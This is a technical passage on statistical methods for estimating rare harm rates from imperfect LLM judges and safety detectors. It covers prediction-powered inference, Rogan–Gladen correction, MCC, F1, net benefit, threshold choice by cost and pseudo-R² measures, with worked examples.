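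With detector A, both Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI do worse than ignoring the detector. PPI++ improves on human labels with either detector, and B helps more than A despite its lower informedness. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) expresses the gain as a multiplier on the number of human labels:

1 / (1 − correlation² × (1 − labelled cases / all cases)).

By this formula, combining the 3,000 labels with A's flags gives an estimate about as precise as 4,100 labels would give alone, and combining them with B's flags is equivalent to about 5,000. These gains are modest, and neither detector is enough for a team that needs ten times the precision.

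Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ does at least as well as any of these methods. In their simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time on each class, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, 90% intervals for one model's win rate over another averaged 0.27–0.30 in width with PPI++ and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which covers nearly every possible win rate. The formulas apply to rare harm, but the experiments do not cover it because the simulated base rates ran only from 10% to 90%.

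PPI assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic, so its estimates can be biased when evaluators enrich their samples. On the enriched sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, A flags 46% when 50% are harmful. PPI would add this 4-point difference to the 2.88% that A flags in the traffic and report a base rate of 6.9%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 1.0%, because enrichment doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Weights based on known chances of selection can correct PPI, but class weights can't, because they require the base rate that the evaluator is trying to estimate.

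For small labelled samples, Shen and colleagues estimate the harm rate, recall and false-positive rate together by maximum likelihood, but restrict recall and the false-positive rate to plausible ranges taken from the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. On toxic comments and on unsafe responses from a language model, the method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting the model separately to cases grouped by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

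### Comparing two models with one set of labels

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, but reusing rates measured on one model can give badly wrong estimates for another if the judge is less accurate on one model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this by comparing the language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had an informedness of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

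| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made an already wrong estimate worse, because dividing by a small informedness magnifies any mismatch in the rates. Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct sign, but its interval missed the true value. As informedness approaches zero, the weight λ does too, so PPI++ relies increasingly on the human labels instead of magnifying noise.

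Fiedler recommends reporting informedness for each model, with an interval, and checking whether it differs between models. When harm is rare, that check can miss differences in the false-positive rate that distort estimates of how often harm occurs. Suppose two models are each harmful in 1% of conversations, but classifier A's false-positive rate is 2% on the first and 2.5% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses medicine more often. A's informedness is almost the same for both, at 0.88 and 0.875. But if a developer uses the first model's error rates to correct the second's harm rate, the estimate is 1.6%, and the developer would conclude that the second model is harmful over 50% more often than the first. Evaluators comparing rare harms should therefore compare the false-positive rates directly, on a large number of harmless cases from each model.

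Correcting each side of a comparison separately may still leave the result inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), this approach reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval that included zero. The researchers concluded that the corrected figure could not support a headline claim.

### When the judge flags nothing

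If a judge flags no cases, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is the negative of the false-positive rate, so the estimate cannot be above zero. For a detector that never flags anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes this case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed mostly because of how the developers had connected the system. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it passed every one.

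Zhang and colleagues argue that a flag rate of zero cannot bound the true rate of harm without independent human data. Once such data have established the classifier's recall, a bound can be calculated. With no flags in 100 conversations, the upper Wilson limit for the flag rate is 3.7%. Dividing this by recall gives an upper limit for the harm rate of about 4% if recall is 0.90, but over 18% if recall is 0.20.

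The researchers also estimate that if a similar gate flagged 10% of conversations, the true defect rate would be 29–56%. They describe this as an illustration, because they assumed a value for specificity and measured recall on recurring types of defect rather than on individual conversations. PPI doesn't require specificity or recall. If the judge flags nothing, both flag rates in the PPI formula are zero, and the estimate is the harm rate in the human-labelled sample.

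## MCC, F1 and the choice of threshold

Informedness leaves out precision, so a detector can score highly and still fill its review queue with false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and F1 both take precision into account. MCC is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here the flag and the reference label:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)).

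It runs from −1 to 1, and random flagging scores about zero. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the same as agreement on harmful cases:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN).

Powers describes F1 as the number of correct flags divided by the average of the number of flags and the number of harmful cases. Detector A makes 2,880 flags, of which 900 are correct, and there are 1,000 harmful cases. The average of 2,880 and 1,000 is 1,940, so its F1 is 900/1,940, or 0.46.

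| Base rate | MCC of A | MCC of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

At a 1% base rate, B scores higher than A on both MCC and F1, although B misses half the harm. A overtakes B at a base rate just over 2%, much as it does on kappa. MCC falls more slowly than F1 as harm becomes rarer. Once false alarms far outnumber catches, F1 and kappa shrink roughly in proportion to the base rate, while MCC shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the base rate.

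F1 does not correct for chance. If half the cases are harmful, flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.667, slightly above B's 0.666. The formula leaves out true negatives, so removing the 97,020 harmless conversations that A did not flag would not change its F1. F1 also depends on which class the evaluator treats as positive, while MCC is the same either way.

### Markedness

Informedness compares how often the detector flags harmful and harmless cases. Markedness compares how common harm is among flagged and unflagged cases:

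markedness = precision − share of unflagged cases that are harmful.

For A this is 31.3% − 0.1%, or 0.31, and for B it is 83.5% − 0.5%, or 0.83. Psychologists call the measure DeltaP, and Powers notes that it predicts how strongly people associate a cue with an outcome.

MCC is the geometric mean of the two (with a minus sign if both are negative):

MCC = √(informedness × markedness).

A scores √(0.88 × 0.311) = 0.52, and B scores √(0.499 × 0.830) = 0.64.

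Both components start from the number of correct flags beyond what chance would produce. For A the excess is 900 − 29 = 871, or 0.0087 of all conversations. Dividing this by base rate × (1 − base rate) gives informedness, and dividing it by flag rate × (1 − flag rate) gives markedness. It follows that

MCC = informedness × √(base rate × (1 − base rate) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))),

which is the square root of the formula that Shen and colleagues give for judging LLM judges.

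If a detector flags as many cases as are harmful, its informedness, markedness, MCC and kappa all equal one another, and so do its recall, precision and F1. Detector A flags nearly three times as many conversations as are harmful, so its markedness is far below its informedness. Detector B flags fewer than are harmful, so its markedness is higher than its informedness.

The formula also lets an evaluator use results from an enriched sample to estimate MCC on real traffic. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, A's MCC is 0.88. Putting the same recall and false-positive rate into the formula with a 1% base rate gives an MCC of 0.52.

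### The case for MCC and the objections

Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, MCC's best-known advocates, argued in 2020 that it is better than accuracy or F1. In a 2021 paper with Niklas Tötsch, they also preferred it to balanced accuracy, informedness and markedness. Their main argument is that MCC is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the error table.

This is plausible because a geometric mean is high only if both of its components are high. The detector that catches all the harm and flags 10% of harmless conversations beat A on informedness, but its MCC is only 0.29. Powers also prefers MCC to kappa as a measure of agreement, because he sees no situation in which kappa would be better.

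But MCC can give the same score to a detector that misses harm and one that raises false alarms, even though most services would prefer one to the other. At a 1% base rate, a detector that caught 276 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and raised no false alarms would have the same MCC as A, which catches 900 and raises 1,980 false alarms.

MCC also changes with the base rate, so values from different test sets are not comparable. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, a particular value is also hard to interpret. The square of MCC is the share of variance that a straight-line fit explains, 27% for A and 41% for B, but a service can't work out from this how much harm it will miss or how many reviewers it needs.

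### How the best threshold moves as harm becomes rarer

When a detector returns scores instead of fixed flags, evaluators often try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest MCC or F1, so their choice of measure also determines the threshold. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, show this with a single model on 10,000 simulated cases, 30% of them positive. They compared three thresholds, with recall of 88%, 76% and 63%. MCC was highest at the threshold with 76% recall. A version of F1 that gives more weight to recall was highest at the threshold with 88% recall, and a version that gives more weight to precision was highest at the one with 63%.

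They then made the positive class rarer. They drew 100,000 cases at a time from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, fitted a logistic regression, and found the threshold with the highest MCC and the threshold with the highest value of their own modified MCC.

| Base rate | Threshold with highest MCC | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall, modified MCC | False-positive rate, modified MCC |
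|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.426 | 0.77 | 10.1% | 0.81 | 12.7% |
| 10% | 0.358 | 0.58 | 3.6% | 0.72 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.166 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 7.1% |

The two classes were equally easy to tell apart throughout, but recall at the MCC optimum fell from 0.77 to 0.32.

F1 and kappa behave worse than MCC. In the same kind of model, the evidence needed to flag a case grows without limit as the base rate approaches zero, so recall tends to zero. With MCC, the evidence needed levels off, and recall falls to a low but nonzero value. When the classes overlap more, recall at the F1 optimum is 0.45 at a 10% base rate, 0.14 at 1% and 0.03 at 0.1%. The same tendency appears in real data on 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. A logistic regression with its threshold set to maximize kappa found 28.8% of those borrowers in the test set. After the researchers removed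 four in five of the borrowers who had fallen behind, to make the class rarer, recall fell to 12.2%.

Their remedy for MCC adds a constant *d* to the flag-rate term, which otherwise becomes tiny when a detector flags very little:

modified MCC = informedness × √((*d* + base rate × (1 − base rate)) / (*d* + flag rate × (1 − flag rate))).

With *d* = 0 this is the ordinary MCC, and as *d* grows it approaches informedness. The constant also ensures that the optimal detector flags every case whose features are more than (1 + 2*d*) / (2*d*) times as likely among harmful cases as among harmless ones. For *d* = 0.1, the value used in the table, this ratio is six. Similar constants in kappa and F1 give similar guarantees.

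Falling recall is not necessarily a fault, though. As harm becomes rarer, each extra catch brings more false alarms, and a sensible service may choose to catch less. In the simulation at a 1% base rate, the threshold that maximises the modified MCC catches more than twice as much harm as the one that maximises the ordinary MCC, but it adds about 17 false alarms for each extra catch. A service that had settled on a threshold of 0.426 when 30% of cases were harmful, and kept it because its misses and false alarms were as serious as before, would catch only about 13% of harm at a 1% base rate, which is less than it would catch at the threshold that maximises MCC.

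Holzmann and Klar's complaint is stronger when the class proportions reflect how researchers collected the data, as in an enriched sample, because a threshold that depends on those proportions is then arbitrary. If the evaluator knows the real base rate, however, reweighting the sample removes the problem without a new measure.

The constant *d* is also hard to set. At a 1% base rate, ordinary MCC ranks B above A, but with *d* = 0.1, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.51. The order changes at a *d* of about 0.0045. A statement about how serious a missed harm is would probably be easier to defend than a value of *d*.

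F1 has a similar hidden setting. Holzmann and Klar's condition for the optimum implies that the best probability threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the model can reach. A weak model that can reach 0.40 has a threshold of 0.20, which at the margin allows four false alarms per harmful case caught. A strong model that can reach 0.90 has a threshold of 0.45, which allows about 1.2. The number of false alarms allowed per catch therefore depends on how good the model is, when it should depend on the consequences of its errors.

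Tuning a threshold on few harmful cases also inflates the measured score. At a base rate of 2.5%, the highest MCC that Holzmann and Klar found across thresholds averaged 0.525 in samples with about 12 positive cases and 0.418 in samples with about 3,200. The extra 0.107 is due to luck, because the search selects whichever threshold happens to fit the small sample best. An evaluator who tunes a threshold should therefore measure performance on a separate set of labels.

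### Choosing by cost

A decision between A and B needs a judgement about the two kinds of error. Suppose a missed harmful conversation is as bad as *w* false alarms. In units of one false alarm, the total cost over 100,000 conversations is:

- Detector A: 1,980 + 100*w*
- Detector B: 99 + 500*w*
- The silent detector: 1,000*w*
- Flagging everything: 99,000

A catches 400 more harmful cases than B but raises 1,881 more false alarms, so A is better than B when *w* is above 1,881 / 400, or about 4.7. Flagging everything is better than A when *w* is above about 970. B is the best of the four options when *w* is between 0.2 and 4.7, and having no detector is best when *w* is below 0.2.

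This calculation needs the real base rate, but only a rough idea of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer a minute and a miss may leave a suicidal person without help, *w* is far above 4.7 and its exact value does not matter. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, A catches 40 more cases than B and raises 1,898 more false alarms, so *w* has to exceed 47 for A to be the better choice.

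The same reasoning sets the threshold for a detector that returns probabilities. Leaving alone a case with probability *p* of harm has an expected cost of *p* × *w*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is the cheaper option when *p* is above

*t* = 1 / (1 + *w*).

If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold is 10%, which doctors often use with the ovarian tumour model. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 false alarms per catch down to 1.5. The researchers argue that the threshold should come from such discussions, not from maximising informedness, which in effect sets it at the base rate. When 1% of cases are harmful, that means accepting 99 false alarms per catch.

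The formula is reliable only if the probabilities are right. If they are not, the evaluator can instead add up the losses from errors at each candidate threshold on a labelled sample, weighted to the real base rate, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. For the tumour model, which underestimated risk, that threshold at nine to one was 6%, compared with 10% from the formula.

### Net benefit

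Net benefit expresses the result of such a comparison as one number. It counts the catches and subtracts the false alarms at their exchange rate:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The factor *t* / (1 − *t*) equals 1 / *w*. A detector that never flags anything has a net benefit of zero, and the maximum is the base rate. For the running example, multiplying by 100,000 gives the equivalent number of harmful conversations caught with no false alarms:

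| One miss is as bad as | Threshold *t* | Detector A | Detector B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | −1,080 | 401 | −98,000 |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 405 | 475 | −23,750 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 680 | 489 | −10,000 |
| 99 false alarms | 1% | 880 | 499 | 0 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 898 | 500 | 901 |

At a ratio of nine to one, A is worth as much as a detector that catches 680 of the 1,000 harmful conversations with no false alarms.

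The first row of the table is each detector's gain in accuracy over never flagging anything, since accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. Dividing the fourth row by the 1,000 harmful conversations gives the informedness of A and B, 0.88 and 0.499. Choosing by informedness therefore means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the ratio rises to 999 when the base rate falls to 0.1%.

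People disagree about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so evaluators usually plot net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds, which statisticians call a decision curve. They look for a detector with a higher net benefit across that range than either flagging nothing or flagging everything. The tumour model achieves this at thresholds between 5% and 40%. At 10%, its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating extensively on everyone. The difference is equivalent to treating about 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no additional unnecessary surgery. It is small because nearly half of the women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a reasonable policy.

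### Why F1 fails both of the STRATOS tests

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their 2024 review for STRATOS, an international group of statisticians that produces guidance on methods. They assessed 32 measures against two criteria.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) judges measures by two properties. A measure is proper if, on average, no set of probabilities scores better than the correct ones. It has a clear focus if it either describes statistical performance without costs or includes costs correctly. Seventeen measures, including the log-likelihood, the pseudo-R² measures and net benefit, have both properties, fourteen have one, and only F1 has neither. MCC, kappa, informedness and accuracy have a clear focus but are improper at most of the thresholds a doctor would choose. An earlier version of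 the paper has the same counts and reaches the same conclusion about F1.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so it in effect treats correctly leaving a harmless case alone as worth nothing. This judgement isn't based on any analysis of how much each kind of error matters.

The lack of properness is easiest to see in the tumour model. The model had underestimated risk, so the researchers corrected its probabilities and kept the 10% threshold, which more women then exceeded. The published rates imply that the corrected model found 427 of the 434 cancers, 13 more than before, and raised 105 more false alarms. That is about eight false alarms for each extra cancer, just under the nine that the threshold allows.

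| At a 10% threshold | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Kappa | 0.592 | 0.392 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Improving the predicted probabilities left net benefit essentially unchanged but lowered F1, MCC and kappa. A team using MCC to choose between the two versions would therefore have kept the one with worse probabilities.

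In a simulation where the researchers knew the true probabilities, the true model had an MCC of 0.190 and an F1 of 0.500 at a 10% threshold. A distorted model, whose probabilities were too extreme and on average too low, had an MCC of 0.338 and an F1 of 0.551. Its net benefit was 0.161, compared with 0.231 for the true model. The distortion had moved many cases below the threshold, which raised MCC and F1 but reduced net benefit, because net benefit at this threshold counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

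According to the review, accuracy does behave properly when the threshold is 0.5, as do informedness and F1 when it equals the base rate. For F1 this is only approximately true, because its best threshold is half the highest F1 rather than the base rate. The two values were close in the simulation, at about 0.28 and 0.30, but in general they differ.

The verdict applies less fully to safety detectors that return only flags, because properness concerns predicted probabilities. Recall, specificity and precision are also improper, yet the reviewers accept them as descriptive measures if authors report them in pairs. The objection about misclassification costs applies to every detector. At a 1% base rate, B has the higher MCC and F1, but it is still the wrong choice for any service that would accept five false alarms to catch one more harmful conversation.

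## Pseudo-R² measures: how they are computed and what the base rate does to them

MCC, F1 and kappa all start from flags. When a detector returns probabilities, an evaluator can also measure how much better they are than those of the null model, which gives every case the base rate. Pseudo-R² measures put this improvement on a scale borrowed from linear regression, in which

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model / squared errors from always predicting the average).

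In linear regression, R² has three equivalent meanings, as UCLA explains: the share of the outcome's variability that the model accounts for, the improvement over a null model, and the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a yes/no outcome, the three usually give different numbers, and statisticians have built different measures on each. Allison cites a review of 12 such measures in *What's the Best R-Squared for Logistic Regression?* (2013) and finds no consensus on which is best.

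### Five definitions

Five of the measures can be computed by hand from the 100 conversations used earlier to explain log-likelihood. One conversation was harmful. The informed model gave it a 0.60 probability of harm and gave each harmless conversation 0.02, for a log-likelihood of −2.51, compared with −5.60 for the null model. In the formulas, L is the likelihood of the model under test (the probability it gave to the exact pattern of outcomes), L₀ is the null model's likelihood and *n* is the number of cases.

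McFadden's R² comes from a 1974 paper by the economist Daniel McFadden on how people choose between alternatives:

McFadden's R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀.

In the example it is 1 − 2.51 / 5.60, or 0.55. Shtatland, Moore and Barton, in *Why We Need an R2 Measure of Fit (and Not Only One)*, interpret it as the information gained from the predictors divided by the information a perfect model would recover.

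Cox and Snell's R² measures the improvement per case:

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − (L₀ / L)^(2/*n*).

The informed model gave the actual outcomes about 22 times the probability that the null model did. The hundredth root of 22 is 1.031, so the model improved the probability of the true outcome by an average of 3.1% per case. The formula converts this to an R² of 0.06. D. R. Cox and E. J. Snell proposed the measure in a 1989 textbook, but RDocumentation, a manual site for the statistics language R, credits G. S. Maddala with an earlier version. With this exponent, the formula gives exactly the ordinary R² in linear regression with normally distributed errors, which is why Allison long recommended the measure.

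The Cox–Snell measure cannot reach 1 for yes/no outcomes. Nagelkerke (1991), in *A note on a general definition of the coefficient of determination*, proposed a modification for such cases, which divides it by its highest possible value:

Nagelkerke's R² = (1 − (L₀ / L)^(2/*n*)) / (1 − L₀^(2/*n*)).

This gives 0.57 in the example. Menard traces the same correction to a 1970 paper by the economists J. G. Cragg and R. S. Uhler.

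The last two measures use the probabilities directly, without logarithms. Tjur (2009), in *Coefficients of Determination in Logistic Regression Models*, proposed what he called the coefficient of discrimination:

Tjur's R² = average predicted probability among harmful cases − average among harmless cases.

Here it is 0.60 − 0.02, or 0.58. The statistician Bradley Efron's measure, from 1978, applies the linear-regression formula to probabilities. If *y* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the predicted probability,

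Efron's R² = 1 − sum of (*y* − *p*)² / sum of (*y* − base rate)².

The squared errors add up to 0.20 for the informed model and 0.99 for the null model, so Efron's R² is 0.80.

Tjur showed that his measure is the average of two others that use squared differences. One is Efron's, which is 0.80 in the example. The other is the spread of the predictions around the base rate as a share of the spread of the outcomes, which is 0.36. Tjur's measure is therefore 0.58.

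UCLA and Allison both describe Efron's measure as the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. The two are often close, but Sharma and McGee (2008) prove in *Estimating Proportion of Explained Variation for an Underlying Linear Model* that for a fitted logistic regression the squared correlation is at least as high as Efron's measure. In the example, the squared correlation is 1 because all harmful cases share one prediction and all harmless cases share another. Efron's measure is much lower because it also takes into account how far 0.60 is from 1.

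### One model, several values

Allison fitted a logistic regression that used six characteristics, including age, education and number of young children, to predict whether each of 753 married women was in the labour force. The average predicted probability was 0.680 among women in the labour force and 0.422 among the others, so Tjur's R² was 0.258. The table also includes UCLA's model predicting which of 200 students scored highly on a writing test.

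| Measure | What counts as explained | 100 conversations | Labour force | Writing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden | Share of the null model's log-likelihood removed | 0.55 | 0.208 | 0.307 |
| Cox–Snell | Average improvement in likelihood per case | 0.06 | 0.248 | 0.299 |
| Nagelkerke | The same, divided by its maximum | 0.57 | 0.332 | 0.436 |
| Tjur | Gap between the two classes' average predictions | 0.58 | 0.258 | not reported |
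| Efron | Share of squared error removed | 0.80 | not reported | 0.330 |

Someone who read these as ordinary R² values could say that the labour-force model explains a fifth or a third of the outcome, depending on the software. SPSS prints the Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke values for a yes/no outcome, while JMP prints McFadden's and Cox–Snell. A report that gives an R² for a detector therefore has to name the measure.

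UCLA advises comparing pseudo-R² values only if they are of the same type and describe the same outcome on the same data. When UCLA added the students' mathematics scores to the model, all the measures rose, McFadden's from 0.307 to 0.363 and Nagelkerke's from 0.436 to 0.500. A good model doesn't have to reach any particular value, as Allison told a reader who had heard that the minimum was 0.5. Allison added that models of yes/no outcomes seldom reach that level.

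### The Cox–Snell ceiling

A perfect model gives every true outcome a probability of 1, so its likelihood is 1. With a continuous outcome, the likelihood is a product of densities, which have no upper limit, and a perfect fit pushes R² all the way to 1. With a yes/no outcome the likelihood stops at 1, and the Cox–Snell measure stops at 1 − L₀^(2/*n*). If *b* is the base rate, this equals

ceiling = 1 − [*b*^*b* × (1 − *b*)^(1 − *b*)]².

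When half the cases are harmful, the term in square brackets is 0.5 and the ceiling reaches its maximum of 0.75. *A Comparison of Logistic Regression Pseudo R2 Indices* (Smith and McKenna, 2013) wrongly states that the Cox–Snell measure can exceed 1.

The ceiling depends on the entropy of the base rate, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the case:

H = −*b* × ln *b* − (1 − *b*) × ln(1 − *b*).

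Entropy is also the null model's log-likelihood per case with the sign reversed, so ln L₀ = −*n* × H. McFadden's R² is the share of this quantity that the model removes, which means that

ln L − ln L₀ = *n* × H × McFadden's R².

Substituting this into the Cox–Snell formula cancels *n* and leaves

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − exp(−2 × H × McFadden's R²).

Shtatland and colleagues derived this relationship between McFadden's R² and Cox and Snell's R², and Sharma and McGee extended it to the other likelihood-based measures. Setting McFadden's R² to 1 gives the ceiling of Cox and Snell's R², and dividing Cox and Snell's R² by that ceiling gives Nagelkerke's R². The three measures therefore rank models in the same order on data with a given base rate.

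| Base rate | Entropy | Cox–Snell ceiling | Cox–Snell when McFadden's is 0.30 | Nagelkerke when McFadden's is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.033 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

At a 1% base rate, a perfect detector would have a Cox–Snell R² of 0.106. The SAS manual entry *Generalized Coefficient of Determination* shows that the software labels this measure "RSquare" and Nagelkerke's version "Max-rescaled RSquare". An evaluator who mistook "RSquare" for an ordinary R² would conclude that a perfect detector explained about a tenth of the variance in the outcome.

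Weighted samples can cause the opposite error. An enriched sample of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations represents 100,000 conversations at a 1% base rate if each harmful one has a weight of 2 and each harmless one a weight of 198. The weighted log-likelihoods are then those of 100,000 cases. If the software still uses 1,000 for *n*, detector A's Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke R² both come out above 0.99, instead of the correct 0.06 and 0.55. SAS has an option that rescales the weights to prevent this. McFadden's R² is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ratio of log-likelihoods unchanged.

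### Nagelkerke's correction and its critics

Allison calls Nagelkerke's correction "purely ad hoc" and thinks it typically produces misleadingly high values. Dividing the Cox–Snell measure by its maximum also removes the measure's main attraction, its exact link to R² in linear regression. Martina Mittlböck and Michael Schemper, who reviewed 12 measures in 1996, object that the correction forces the maximum to 1 but has not been shown to adjust lower values appropriately. Shtatland and colleagues repeat this objection.

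These objections matter much less when harm is rare. At a low base rate the entropy H is small, and 1 − exp(−*x*) is almost equal to *x* when *x* is small, so the Cox–Snell measure is close to 2 × H × McFadden's R² and its ceiling is close to 2 × H. Nagelkerke's R², which divides the measure by its ceiling, is therefore close to McFadden's R². Sharma and McGee show that Nagelkerke's R² is higher than McFadden's for any model between useless and perfect, but the difference is at most about 0.014 at a 1% base rate. On a balanced test set it can be as large as 0.17.

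Nagelkerke's R² is zero for any model that does no better than the null model, whatever the base rate, because L then equals L₀ and the numerator is zero. A separate criticism by UCLA, that two such models can get different Nagelkerke values on different outcomes, is therefore mistaken.

The case for Nagelkerke's measure is strongest when the yes/no label comes from a cutoff on a continuous scale. Sharma and McGee give the example of diabetes, which doctors diagnose when blood glucose passes a set level. A researcher who has only the diagnoses may still want to know how much of the variation in glucose the predictors explain. Content reviewers also use a cutoff if they judge severity on a scale and label everything above a certain point harmful.

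Sharma and McGee simulated such data 10,000 times for each combination of settings and compared eight measures with the true share of variation explained on the continuous scale. When the true share was 0.50 and the base rate 10%, the mean squared error was 0.0215 for Nagelkerke's measure, 0.0422 for McFadden's and 0.1049 for Cox–Snell. A less common measure, a rescaled version of Aldrich and Nelson's, had the lowest error, 0.0133. Smith and McKenna also found that this measure was closest to the R² of a linear regression on the continuous scale, with Nagelkerke's next. They doubt, however, that matching that R² is the right target, since logistic regression doesn't minimise squared errors. Nagelkerke's advantage over McFadden's must also disappear at very low base rates, where the two measures are nearly equal.

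### Does McFadden's measure depend on the base rate?

Menard recommends McFadden's R² for logistic regression because it measures the reduction in the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, as R² does in linear regression, and because it is "not sensitive to the base rate". He reports that the alternatives, including the Cox–Snell, Nagelkerke and ordinary R², rise as the base rate goes from zero to 50%, which he considers a serious fault. Sharma and McGee, by contrast, describe all of these measures as sensitive to the base rate.

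Smith and McKenna tested seven measures by simulation. They drew samples of 200 cases with four predictors and a continuous outcome, and turned the outcome into a yes/no variable by cutting it at different points. Cutting at the median gave a base rate of 50%, and cutting at the 90th percentile gave 10%. Each figure in the table is an average over 2,500 samples.

| Measure | 10% base rate | 20% | 50% |
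|---|---|---|---|
| McFadden | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| McFadden, adjusted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cox–Snell | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Nagelkerke | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Efron | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The adjusted version of McFadden's measure subtracts a penalty for the number of predictors:

adjusted McFadden's R² = 1 − (ln L − number of predictors) / ln L₀.

With four predictors and 200 cases, the penalty is about 0.06 at a 10% base rate and 0.03 at 50%, because the null log-likelihood is smaller in magnitude when the outcome is rarer. At least part of the rise in the unadjusted measure therefore comes from overfitting, the model fitting chance patterns in the sample. The flat adjusted values support Menard, and the Cox–Snell values fall steeply, as expected from that measure's ceiling.

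But the simulation didn't include base rates below 10%, and it made the outcome rarer by moving the cutoff for a positive case from the median to the 90th percentile. The cases that still count as positive are more extreme and tend to have more extreme predictors. For a content service, this would be like narrowing the definition of harm to the worst cases. The base rate can also fall because harmful conversations make up less of the traffic while the definition stays the same, as happens when an evaluator moves from an enriched sample to deployment. In that case, the detector's recall and false-positive rate do not change.

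The running example can show what McFadden's R² does in that situation. Suppose again that a detector's flag is the only predictor in a logistic regression. For detector A at a 1% base rate, the model's log-likelihood is −2,577, compared with −5,600 for the null model, so McFadden's R² is 0.54. For a yes/no flag like this,

McFadden's R² = mutual information / entropy,

where mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the flag. A's flag thus supplies 54% of the information needed to identify the harmful conversations.

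| Base rate | McFadden, A | Nagelkerke, A | Tjur, A | McFadden, B | Tjur, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

So Menard's claim does not hold as a general rule. A's value hardly changes between base rates of 50% and 10%, then falls steadily below 10%. Someone who studied only the higher range could easily conclude that the base rate doesn't matter. B's value rises from 0.31 to 0.39 as harm becomes rarer and then falls again, so the base rate's effect has no consistent direction to correct for.

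The fall at low base rates has a simple cause. When harm is very rare, each harmful case contributes a nearly fixed amount of information, which depends only on the detector:

D = recall × ln(recall / false-positive rate) + (1 − recall) × ln((1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)).

The uncertainty to be removed per harmful case keeps growing, however, because it takes more information to find one case among 10,000 than one among 100. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

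McFadden's R² ≈ D / (1 + ln(1 / base rate)).

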